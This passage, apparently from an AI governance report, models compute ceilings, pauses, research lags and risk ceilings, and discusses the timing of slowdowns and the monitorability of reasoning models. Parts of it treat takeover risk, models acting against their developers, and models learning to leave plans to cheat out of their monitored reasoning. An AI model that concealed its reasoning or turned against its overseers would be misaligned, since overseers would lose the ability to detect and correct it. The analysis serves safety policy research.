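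The study has other limitations, which could bias its results in different directions. It counts only the experiments that researchers reported when they introduced a method. They may have used far more compute on failed attempts, and others may have used still more to show that the method works at scale. It also leaves out post-training and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, or look for different kinds of improvements.

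Research has also come to use more compute. Among improvements that used a significant amount, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued until 2028, a typical project would use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks limits at those levels might slow progress, although they would be well below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. Part of the growth may have happened only because researchers had more compute available.

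This suggests that algorithms would keep improving under a ceiling, but more slowly. The estimate of 4.2 years, which assumes the threefold rate, is therefore more likely to be too short than too long, unless AI speeds up the research, which a ceiling on training wouldn't prevent.

### A pause while chips accumulate

To work out the effect of a pause while compute keeps growing, one can use Gan's model of development between the AI Futures Project's two milestones. Capability, F, is 0 at Automated Coder and 1 at Top-expert-dominating AI. Compute grows exponentially:

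K(t) = K₀ × e^(Gt)

K₀ is the compute a company starts with, t is the number of months since Automated Coder and G is the monthly growth rate. Capability then grows at this speed:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

The term xK is the compute used for capability research, where K is the company's total compute and x is the share that goes to this research. The exponent ε determines how much faster research goes with more compute. The function φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by a model of capability F, and it represents AI speeding up its own development.

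In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months and half of it goes to capability research. The exponent is 0.5, so quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research. For a given amount of compute, research is also ten times as fast at the second milestone as at the first. Without a pause, the company takes 18 months to get from the first milestone to the second. These numbers are partly the AI Futures Project's judgements and partly illustrations.

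One can work out the effect of a pause by keeping track of how much research the company misses. Leaving aside the help from better models, research speed doubles every 12 months in this scenario, because compute quadruples. The research completed by month t is therefore proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. By month 18 this comes to 1.83 units, which is what the company needs to finish. If r is the fraction of those units it has completed, the equations give:

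F = −log₁₀(1 − 0.9r)

This curve steepens because of the help from better models. Capability is only 0.26 halfway through the research, and it rises to 1 during the second half.

If the company pauses for the first six months, it misses 2^0.5 − 1 = 0.41 units of research. At month 18 it has completed 77% of the research, so its capability is about 0.52 instead of 1. But it now has eight times the compute it had at the start, so it finishes only 2.4 months late.

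If the company pauses from month 12 to month 18 instead, it misses 0.83 units, twice as much. Capability at month 18 is still 0.29, where it was when the pause began, and the company finishes about 4.4 months late.

So the effect of a pause of a given length can look very different depending on when it is measured. At month 18, the early pause seems to have reduced the company's progress by nearly half. By the time the company reaches the second milestone, it has made up 3.6 of the 6 months.

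### Compute overhang and catching up

The recovery comes from compute overhang. In Gan's scenario, a company that pauses for six months resumes with twice as many chips. An early pause sets the company back less because it misses research that it would have done with few chips, and it later catches up using many more.

How much of the lost time the company recovers depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, and development still took 18 months at full speed, the early pause would delay the end of development by about 3.2 months. If the company added no chips during the pause, the delay would be the full six months. Gan also considers development that takes 36 months without a pause. Compute then has more time to grow, so the same early pause would delay the end by less than a month.

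The model doesn't account for the possibility that a pause might itself slow the growth of compute. Investors may not want to pay for chips that developers can't use for training. This is a good reason to expect less catching up than the model predicts, though a weaker one if companies can sell inference on the new chips. The model also leaves out improvements that people might design during the pause and test afterward, which would help developers catch up faster.

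Catching up also leaves less time at the highest capability levels. The company takes 2.9 months to get from 0.5 to 1 without a pause, 2.5 months after the early pause, and 2.2 months after the later one.

Longer pauses make this worse. If the company paused for two years at the start, it would resume with 16 times the compute and complete the 18 months of development in about 6.5 months, covering the upper half in 1.4 months. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to very fast progress when an international agreement ends.

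People might not notice an acceleration in time. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues' capability scale usually detected a sudden doubling of speed within two to three months, but it also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations where the speed hadn't changed. The upper half of development in Gan's scenario takes about two to three months, even without a long pause.

Overhang is a poor argument against all pauses, though. A company can't reach the second milestone before it resumes development, so it can recover at most the 18 months that development would have taken without a pause. A ten-year pause would still delay that milestone by at least eight and a half years. The main problem with a long pause is how fast AI advances after the pause ends.

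Governments could prevent the surge by also limiting research compute after the pause. In Gan's scenario, a company could resume after six months with 25% of its compute in research instead of 50%. That would give it the research compute it would have had at the same stage without the pause, so every milestone would arrive exactly six months late. After a one-year pause, the equivalent share would be 12.5%. The company could use the rest of its compute for customers or safety research.

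This is a sensible addition to any pause, but it requires inspectors to distinguish capability research from other work, a problem that a complete halt to training largely avoids. Developers would also have many more chips they could use to break the rules.

### Minimum shares and research lags

Rules that slow research without stopping it can have different effects at different capability levels. The AI Futures Project modelled its minimum shares (70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research) and its nine-month lag, assuming each begins at the Automated Coder milestone. It found that progress is faster under the lag than under the minimum shares at lower capability levels, but slower at higher ones.

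Gan's equations help explain this. The table applies them to the AI Futures Project's rules and to the six-month pauses, and shows how many months after Automated Coder the company reaches each capability level. For the minimum shares, it sets capability research at 10% of compute, double the free 5%, to allow for leakage from safety research.

| Rule | F = 0.25 | F = 0.5 | F = 0.75 | F = 1 | Months from 0.5 to 1 |
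|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 11.0 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| Six-month pause at the start | 14.4 | 17.8 | 19.5 | 20.4 | 2.5 |
| Six-month pause at month 12 | 11.0 | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 2.2 |
| Minimum shares | 19.0 | 24.5 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 3.7 |
| Nine-month lag | 13.6 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 6.0 |

The minimum shares cut research compute to a fifth, which makes research about 2.2 times slower with the same chips and model. This adds the most time where development was already slow. The company is 7.9 months behind when capability reaches 0.25, and falls only another 2.3 months behind by the end.

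The delay from the lag builds up gradually. At first, models improve so slowly that one from nine months ago is almost as useful as the latest, and research is only about 1.2 times slower. As the company approaches the second milestone, its newest model is close to 1 but the model doing the research is at about 0.36, so research is more than four times slower than it would be with the newest model.

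The lag therefore delays the end less than the minimum shares do, but more than doubles the time the company spends in the upper half. In this scenario, the minimum shares are better for someone who mainly wants to postpone Top-expert-dominating AI, and the lag is better for someone who wants more time with models just below that level.

That comparison depends on AI greatly speeding up research. Even with a tenfold speed-up, Gan finds that a lag would have to last 21 months to cause a year's delay. Under the minimum shares, a company would need five times as many chips to restore its original research speed immediately.

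The effect of a limit also depends on who loses compute. If a rule moves compute from customers to safety research and capability research keeps its share, capability advances as it would have without the rule, unless the safety work itself advances it.

A ceiling on risk lets companies advance as fast as they can make their models safe, so it doesn't fix the dates. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling that causes a 12-month delay would cause a 25-month delay if safety research were half as productive, and a 52-month delay if it were a quarter as productive.

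### Which limits lower the final level

Every rule in the table leads to the same final capability level. Pauses, minimum shares and lags affect only when developers reach it, even if governments make the minimum shares or lags permanent. They would lower the final level only if something else stopped progress in the meantime.

A cap on measured capability limits the level reached by developers who obey it, however good their algorithms become. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed to exceed the cap each year, so more and more people could do so. A ceiling on risk would also limit capability if safety research failed, because developers would have to stop at the level where risk reached the ceiling unless somebody found a way to make more capable models safer.

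As long as algorithms keep improving, a fixed ceiling on training compute only delays the date when AI reaches a given capability level. To hold capability at one level, governments would have to lower the ceiling as fast as algorithms improved. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP over five years. If they improved 60-fold a year, it would have to fall that far in about 16 months.

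The alternative is to restrict research, as MIRI's draft agreement would. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. They would also need them early, because they can't take back a method once researchers have published it. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could recover hidden chips, though with difficulty.

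A ceiling on training can't bring capability below the level of the best model that already exists, because even a company that deleted every copy of its model would have no reliable way to prove this to another country. Developers routinely make many copies of a model's weights during training, and the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

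To make a ceiling permanent, governments would have to impose it before anyone trained a model above it, keep finding the chips that could be used to exceed it, and stop both people and AI from improving the methods. If an existing model could already do AI research on its own, restricting human researchers would accomplish little, and governments would also have to monitor inference.

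## When to slow down, and for how long

Most limits only delay when AI reaches a given capability level, so their value depends on what people learn in the extra time and what can go wrong during it. A slowdown in which nobody learns anything can make a catastrophe more likely.

### The risk of having a model and the risk of building the next one

State hazard is the risk per month while a model of a given capability exists. A model in use could act against its developers on any day, so the total risk grows with time. Step hazard is the risk from each advance to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

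Gan combines the two in one equation, in which the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

λ is the hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. The state hazard of a model with capability F is h(F). The step hazard for each unit of capability gained is k(F), which the equation multiplies by the speed of development, dF/dt. S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for testing models and controlling them. Each time S rises by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), both hazards halve.

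Adding up the hazard rate over all the months gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe is then:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

### When a pause adds risk

During a pause, capability doesn't change, so step hazard drops to zero. But developers still have to take the same steps afterward, and state hazard continues in the meantime. A pause therefore increases total risk if nobody learns anything and nothing else changes.

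Suppose the current model has a state hazard of 1% a month and the step to the next model carries a hazard of 0.2. Ignoring the danger from the next model once it exists, the probability of catastrophe is 18% if the developer takes the step immediately. If it waits a year and learns nothing, the cumulative hazard is 0.32 and the probability is 27%. If research steadily halves both hazards during that year, the wait adds about 0.09 to the cumulative hazard and the step adds 0.1. The probability is then 17%, so halving the risk of the step barely makes up for the risk of waiting.

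Gan gives a general test for this. If development afterward would proceed at the same pace as before, another month of waiting is worthwhile when:

m × A > w

Here m is the monthly rate at which research lowers later hazards, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the current model. In the example, m is about 0.058, so the left side is 0.0116 and the right side is 0.01.

In Gan's main scenario, which begins when AI fully automates software engineering, waiting easily passes this test at first. The left side is about 50 times the right because the first model isn't very dangerous and nearly all the risk lies ahead. The two sides become equal after about 16 of the 18 months that development takes at full speed. By then the current model is dangerous, and little risk remains that new knowledge could reduce.

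Growing compute can change the result, because a company that keeps adding chips during a pause moves faster afterward and spends less time with its most dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70% even if safety research achieves nothing. If the pause starts at month 15, the probability rises to about 83%.

Rules that slow research without stopping it don't have this advantage. If safety research is useless, minimum shares of compute that delay development by a year raise the probability by about 5 points, compared with about 17 points for a research lag that causes the same delay. Most of a lag's extra time comes near the highest capability level, where state hazard is greatest.

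### Keeping a risk ceiling and a deadline

Gan asks whether a government could promise both to cap monthly risk and to delay no capability level by more than 12 months. The cap is 4.9% a month in total, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The 12-month limit represents the time before a rival would catch up.

If nobody did any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so reaching the ceiling requires halving the hazard about 5.8 times. A company that put all its compute into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the company has 30 months.

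But the estimate of 2.9 months depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan infers this productivity from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could lower the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. He treats the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual rate and compute does not grow. For such a pause to lower the chance that much, each month of research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

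If safety research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as this, no rule could fulfill both promises. Even 30 months of nothing but safety research wouldn't produce enough knowledge, and a company also has to use some of its compute to develop the model.

Gan's solution is for the company to put all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months, and only then start development. Its total compute quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original development path with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the other seven eighths into safety research. Every capability level arrives exactly a year late, and the hazard stays under the ceiling as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as estimated. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor rule one out.

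If research is as productive as estimated, the probability of catastrophe in the scenario is 75% at full speed and 2% under this policy of learning first. Under the policy, the probability rises to 8% if research is only 69% as productive as estimated. The usual comparison of 8% with 75% understates the policy's benefit because it assumes less productive research for the policy than for full speed.

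Under this policy, customers would get no service for 30 months. They would lose everything the company could have offered them in the first two years, but only 13% of its value over five years, because AI services become far more valuable after development ends. The policy would be harder to carry out than the 13% suggests, because a company without customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for chips, yet the scenario assumes that its compute keeps doubling every six months.

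With better evidence about safety research, keeping the promises would mean losing fewer services. If a government could be sure that research was at least as productive as estimated, the company could learn for only 7.5 months and then use about 39% of its compute to serve customers. Customers would lose about 4% of services over five years, though still about half the value of the first two years. The probability of catastrophe would again be 8%.

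The inputs to these results are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. They include the 18 months of development, the 75% and 40% risks, and the year before a rival catches up. Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites forecasters who gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%.

A lower starting risk wouldn't change the 57% and 69% thresholds if the government also lowered the ceiling in proportion. If development took 36 months at full speed, learning first would mean giving up 43% of five-year services instead of 13%. The policy also depends on early lessons remaining useful. If half of all safety knowledge became obsolete as models advanced, the company would need research to be slightly more productive than estimated.

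A ceiling without a deadline has a different weakness. Gan finds that if safety research were only a quarter as productive as estimated, the ceiling would raise the total probability of catastrophe from 75% to 95%. The company would stay under the monthly limit but spend years with dangerous models while waiting for safety research to catch up.

### Early or late

People disagree about whether to slow down before AI can fully automate software engineering, and about whether to use the available delay soon after that point or save it for the most capable models.

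The AI Futures Project argues for saving much of the slowdown for high capability levels, for the same reasons that it prefers a risk ceiling to fixed shares of compute. A month of slowdown should be worth more at those levels, because mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research and governance.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a similar argument. Once researchers have a system with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he leaves loosely defined, they can test it directly and use it in their own work, instead of studying only its predecessors. He assumes that safety progress will then be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then roughly back to its earlier rate before becoming very slow. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years between building the system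 and fully deploying it. Speeding up development beforehand can even be worthwhile, because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner.

Gan's calculations give a reason to use the delay earlier. Safety knowledge protects every later model, so lessons from the first months reduce the most risk. In his scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the start, when it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The start remains the best time even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development.

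Waiting to pause has a clear advantage only if research gets more productive and early lessons also become obsolete. If productivity triples and half of all knowledge is lost along the way, the best time to start the pause is a little after month nine. Even then the gain is small, with a 27% chance of catastrophe compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

The two arguments therefore depend on whether lessons from today's models will apply to later ones, a doubt Amodei also raised about studying the models of 2023. If the design of the final system is still unknown, early safety research could lose far more than half its value, and Bostrom's advice would look better. But a developer that plans to stop late has to recognise the right moment, and in Gan's full-speed scenario three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

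The AI Futures Project is not confident about whether developers should slow down before AI automates software engineering, but it is confident that they should be slowing aggressively by roughly the Automated Coder milestone. Team members' median estimates for its arrival range from 2027 to 2030. If the milestone is very near, the project thinks developers should start slowing aggressively immediately.

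The team disagrees about slowing aggressively now, partly because its members expect the milestone at different times. Some think it would clearly be good in expectation, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good. They all want to try moderate slowing now, so that companies and governments learn how to do it.

Early slowing might also be the only slowing that happens. A government that plans to act later could change its mind. Developers could also pass more dangerous milestones while the government is still deciding whether AI has reached the one it planned to act on. The AI Futures Project adds that an early slowdown sets a precedent, which makes a later one easier.

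Bostrom fears the opposite effect. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Calls for a pause could also discredit those who make them if nobody stops and no catastrophe follows. The 2023 letter is slight evidence against this second fear, because developers ignored it and support for slowing down still grew over the next three years. No comparable case shows what happens after a real pause that seems to have been unnecessary.

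Slowing early also uses up some of a country's lead over its rivals, which leaves less time for slowing later. The AI Futures Project says this may not hold, because a country with poor security may lose its best models to thieves as soon as it trains them. If it used an early slowdown to improve security, it could end up with more time at the dangerous capability levels.

Moderate slowing now seems the better choice, mainly because institutions need practice and a small trial has little downside. The case for aggressive slowing today is weaker because it depends heavily on a forecast about which members of even one small team disagree by several years.

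### Lives lost by waiting

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. His paper considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence works, it keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when:

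(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, so it isn't an argument against waiting. When safety can improve, Bostrom derives the delay that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy:

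t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching now, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Risk of launching now | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
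|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves quickly, people don't need to wait long. If it hardly improves, many of them will die before waiting does much good.

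This explains why the best pause length differs so much between the two models. Among the pauses Gan compares, the least risky option is either no pause or the longest one the deadline allows, because safety research makes each further month of waiting less dangerous. In Bostrom's model, people keep dying of ordinary causes at the same rate, however good safety research becomes.

That constant death rate probably makes Bostrom's short delays too short. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The formula assumes 2.5%, which gives the right average life expectancy but exaggerates how many people would die during a delay of a year or two. With a rate of 0.75%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. That overcorrects somewhat, since today's population would age during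 the wait, but it shows that the best delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate.

The best length of delay also depends on other assumptions. If people care 3% less about each further year into the future, it rises from 8 months to about 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, the best delay is shorter. A medical breakthrough that greatly reduced ageing without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful and could justify a much longer delay.

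People also differ in how long they can wait. Bostrom points out that someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off tends to favor an earlier date. These differences could also lead to a pause that never ends, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group of them may prefer to wait a little longer.

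In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent under present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's narrow measure he has more to gain from an early launch than most people do. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration anyway.

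Bostrom had anticipated part of this. In his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and wrote that he had set aside the goal of minimising existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a similar permanent disaster. This omission matters more than any of the numbers because, if future people also count, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive today.

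In a 2003 paper, Bostrom found that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. If civilisation could last another million years, a ten-year delay would use up 0.001% of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.001 percentage points.

Binder also considers humanity as a whole, but includes other dangers that accumulate while people wait. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch in this model is when safety improves only as fast as those other dangers accumulate. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to take. The model also suggests that people who care only about their own survival should accept higher risks than humanity should, so better safety methods might encourage them to launch sooner.

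### Growth and existential risk

The economist Charles Jones studies a similar trade-off between income and survival in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He considers how long society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

For example, suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. After 20 years, people would be almost seven times as rich, and the accumulated risk would be about 18%. Another year is worthwhile only if a further 10% of income makes life more than about 1% better, which is plausible for someone who can't afford enough food but probably not for someone who already has almost everything money can buy.

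Jones's conclusion changes if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. Society should then accept much more risk, because the people who run AI would be trading one danger to their lives for another rather than safety for money. The result also depends on keeping the yearly risk constant, which leaves out the main argument for slowing down, that safety research would lower the risk.

Getting richer can make people more careful. Bostrom describes a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build extremely dangerous technology but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then improve long-run survival by shortening the dangerous period, even if it raised the risk in the near term. The argument depends on societies using their wealth for protection. If AI companies became richer and more capable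 without spending on protection, faster growth would only bring the danger forward.

Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), separate risk that accumulates over time (state hazard) from risk that comes with progress (step hazard). Gan makes the same distinction. If each step is equally dangerous at any speed, slowing down adds months of state hazard without reducing the total step hazard. Going faster can then be safer, unless people would use the extra time to learn.

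The conclusion can reverse if rushing makes each step more dangerous. Suppose doubling the speed of development quadruples the monthly step hazard. Development takes half as many months, so the total step hazard doubles, and slowing to half speed would halve it. Gan acknowledges that this could also reverse his result about useless safety research, since a company that catches up quickly after a pause would then take more dangerous steps.

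Much of the practical case for pacing relies on this assumption. When Hammond asks for buffers between models, he is in effect claiming that moving to the next model is more dangerous if developers haven't tested the last one. The Hugging Face attack gives that claim some support, since OpenAI was testing its agents faster than its staff could understand what the agents did. But nobody has measured how much the danger increases with speed.

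### Speed limits that change with the evidence

None of these models can give a reliable date, because nobody knows the risks or how fast safety research will reduce them. A government could instead set a rule that depends on what people learn.

Bostrom models this by adding safety tests. A decision-maker starts without knowing whether the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 99% or something in between. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and more dangerous systems fail more often. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This plan does better than any launch date fixed in advance, even though the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. It works only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

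Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn about a technology's dangers. The developer can learn by advancing the technology or by waiting. They find that the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology can advance in a given period. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would have no reason to abandon it later.

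Their result depends on waiting being informative. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considers a developer who learns only by advancing the technology. In that case, the regulator's best policy is a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota, which limits how far the technology goes rather than how fast. So if people can learn about AI's dangers only by building more capable models, the case for a speed limit is much weaker.

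A worst-case guarantee may also slow a technology that turns out to be safe, because the regulator prepares for the least favorable way of learning. A regulator who cared about the average outcome might allow faster development. But protection against the worst case seems reasonable when a mistake could be permanent, and when the developers know much more than the regulator does.

Such a rule for AI might limit growth in frontier capability to 7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about half the recent rate. The limit could be lowered after a serious incident and raised after good progress in monitoring. Unlike a pause, this form of pacing wouldn't require anyone to choose the right month to stop, but the regulator would have to measure capability well enough to notice when a company went too fast.

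## How a limit changes which kinds of AI get built

Developers who run into a limit still have staff, chips and investors, so they turn to work that the limit doesn't restrict. A limit therefore affects which kinds of AI get built, as well as how soon AI reaches a given capability level. Much of that influence is an unwanted side effect, but some people want a limit mainly to steer developers toward safer designs.

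### The Washington Naval Treaty

Navies responded to a numerical limit in this way a century ago. In February 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty to stop a race to build battleships. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but didn't limit how many a navy could have. All five navies soon built cruisers of about that size, larger than most earlier ones. A second treaty, in 1930, limited the total tonnage of cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches. Japan then designed cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, and replaced those guns with 8-inch ones after the treaties expired.

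The treaty also let each navy build up to two large aircraft carriers from capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Carriers were experimental in 1922, but they became more important than battleships in the Second World War. Both Japanese conversions took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Navies would probably have built large carriers eventually because aircraft kept improving, but the treaty gave them spare hulls and a reason to start early.

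This is a good reason to expect AI developers to build up to any limit a government sets. But the comparison fails in an important way, because a navy couldn't get a battleship by improving its cruisers, whereas an AI developer can use better algorithms or longer reasoning to reach the capability that a compute ceiling is supposed to prevent. Tonnage also remained a fair measure of a ship's power for years, while developers get more capability from the same number of FLOP every year. And a model is easier to hide than a battleship under construction, because a copy fits on a hard drive.

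### Under a ceiling on training compute

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) considered a ceiling set by scarcity instead of law. Leading models were training on about 15 trillion tokens of text, out of an estimated 300 trillion in the world, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly been disappointed by their latest big pretraining runs. Caputo called the highest capability that developers could reach by scaling up pretraining alone the "pretraining frontier". He expected them to get past it with reasoning models, AI-generated training data, and automated research.

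Developers have since moved in all three directions. OpenAI, for example, focused on reasoning for GPT-5. But pretraining later began to improve quickly again, so the shortage Caputo described was at most temporary. This is strong evidence that developers can switch methods when one becomes less rewarding, and switch back later. It is less clear how much a shortage pushes them to switch, because they might have adopted reasoning anyway once they saw how well it worked.

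A legal ceiling would restrict training compute for longer, so developers would have more reason to invest in alternatives such as more efficient algorithms. Barnett, who studied how much compute this research needs, thinks strict limits could shift it toward methods that take less compute to develop and work best in models trained with little compute. DeepSeek, which works under American restrictions on chip exports, developed 5 of the 17 improvements he catalogued for its V3 model. This shows that a company with restricted access to chips can still innovate, but not that the restrictions caused the innovation. Developers also tend to cite their own work, which inflates the count.

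Developers could also build smaller, more specialised models. Aguirre expects this under his proposed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, and points out that the cost of inference already leads companies to distil large models into small ones. Specialised models can be very efficient. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Aguirre suggests that a developer might spend half its permitted compute on a general model and the other half on training it to superhuman ability in a narrower field.

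Specialisation has limits, however. Aguirre notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive itself safely, even though driving looks like a narrow task. Developers may find that many valuable jobs also require broad knowledge, and so keep making their models as general as the ceiling allows.

Another alternative is to train a model further after the main run. A 2023 survey by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which Barnett cites, covered methods such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most raised benchmark scores as much as using five times the training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Whether a ceiling prevents this depends on its wording. MIRI's draft agreement and Aguirre's rules both count later training. The EU's AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo thinks regulators might have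 to interpret that phrase quite broadly to cover what makes reasoning models capable.

Finally, developers could let models reason for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning only briefly, which is direct evidence that inference can replace some training. It doesn't show that the smaller model could match the larger one if both reasoned at length, so a training ceiling would probably still limit what AI could do on the hardest tasks.

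A ceiling could also change who builds frontier models. Once the leaders can't get ahead by using more compute, followers can catch up. Caputo expects chips to become easier to get as demand for large runs falls, and some researchers might leave to start their own companies. Regulators would then have more companies to watch, working in more varied ways. Caputo suggests that they monitor the main directions of research instead of every company, since there are probably fewer directions than companies. He acknowledges that the number of competitors might not grow, because inference could need so many chips that the largest companies keep their advantage.

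### When compute has to serve customers

If a government required AI companies to use all their compute to serve customers, the companies could no longer compete by training better models. They would have to lower the price of existing models or make them more useful. If engineers halved the compute needed to run a model, the same chips could serve twice as many customers or let the model reason for twice as long.

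Companies could also build better software around their models, such as tools for searching documents or checking code. Davidson and colleagues surveyed many such methods, some of which need no further training. AI products would therefore keep improving for a while, even though the models stayed the same.

This could be valuable. Aguirre quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, as saying that models of GPT-4's size, with further fine-tuning, could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth. That is one person's guess, made when models were much weaker. Nobody has tried such a rule, so the evidence comes mostly from companies that already cut inference costs for commercial reasons.

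The rule could also move AI research outside the frontier companies. If it restricts only what those companies do, a customer could still use their models to design better algorithms. The AI Futures Project suggests a ban on buying AI-generated data, but this wouldn't stop a customer from using what it learned to train its own model.

### The cost of models that people can monitor

A monitorability test or a limit on risk gives developers a reason to build models whose reasoning people can read, even if this makes them more expensive to run. OpenAI found that in almost every setting it studied, monitoring a model's written reasoning worked much better than monitoring only its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor.

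A company may be able to replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, has similar ability and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more inference compute in total, and OpenAI calls this extra compute the "monitorability tax". For example, suppose the larger model uses 10 units of compute per token and writes 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, while the smaller one uses 2 units per token but writes 8,000 tokens. The larger model uses 10,000 units and the smaller one 16,000, so the tax is 60%.

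Few companies would voluntarily pay 60% more to run a smaller model that is easier to monitor if their competitors didn't. But if a rule forbids the model that is harder to monitor, the only alternative to the smaller model is no new model at all, and the extra running cost may then seem worth paying. The AI Futures Project thinks a risk ceiling would even encourage companies to agree on safer, less efficient algorithms, since each company would get a lower risk estimate.

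Such a ceiling would also give companies a reason to stop punishing models for what they write in their reasoning. Punishing a model for writing that it plans to cheat may only teach it to leave the plan out. A company that stops this training loses one way to improve a model's behaviour, but is more likely to notice when the model misbehaves.

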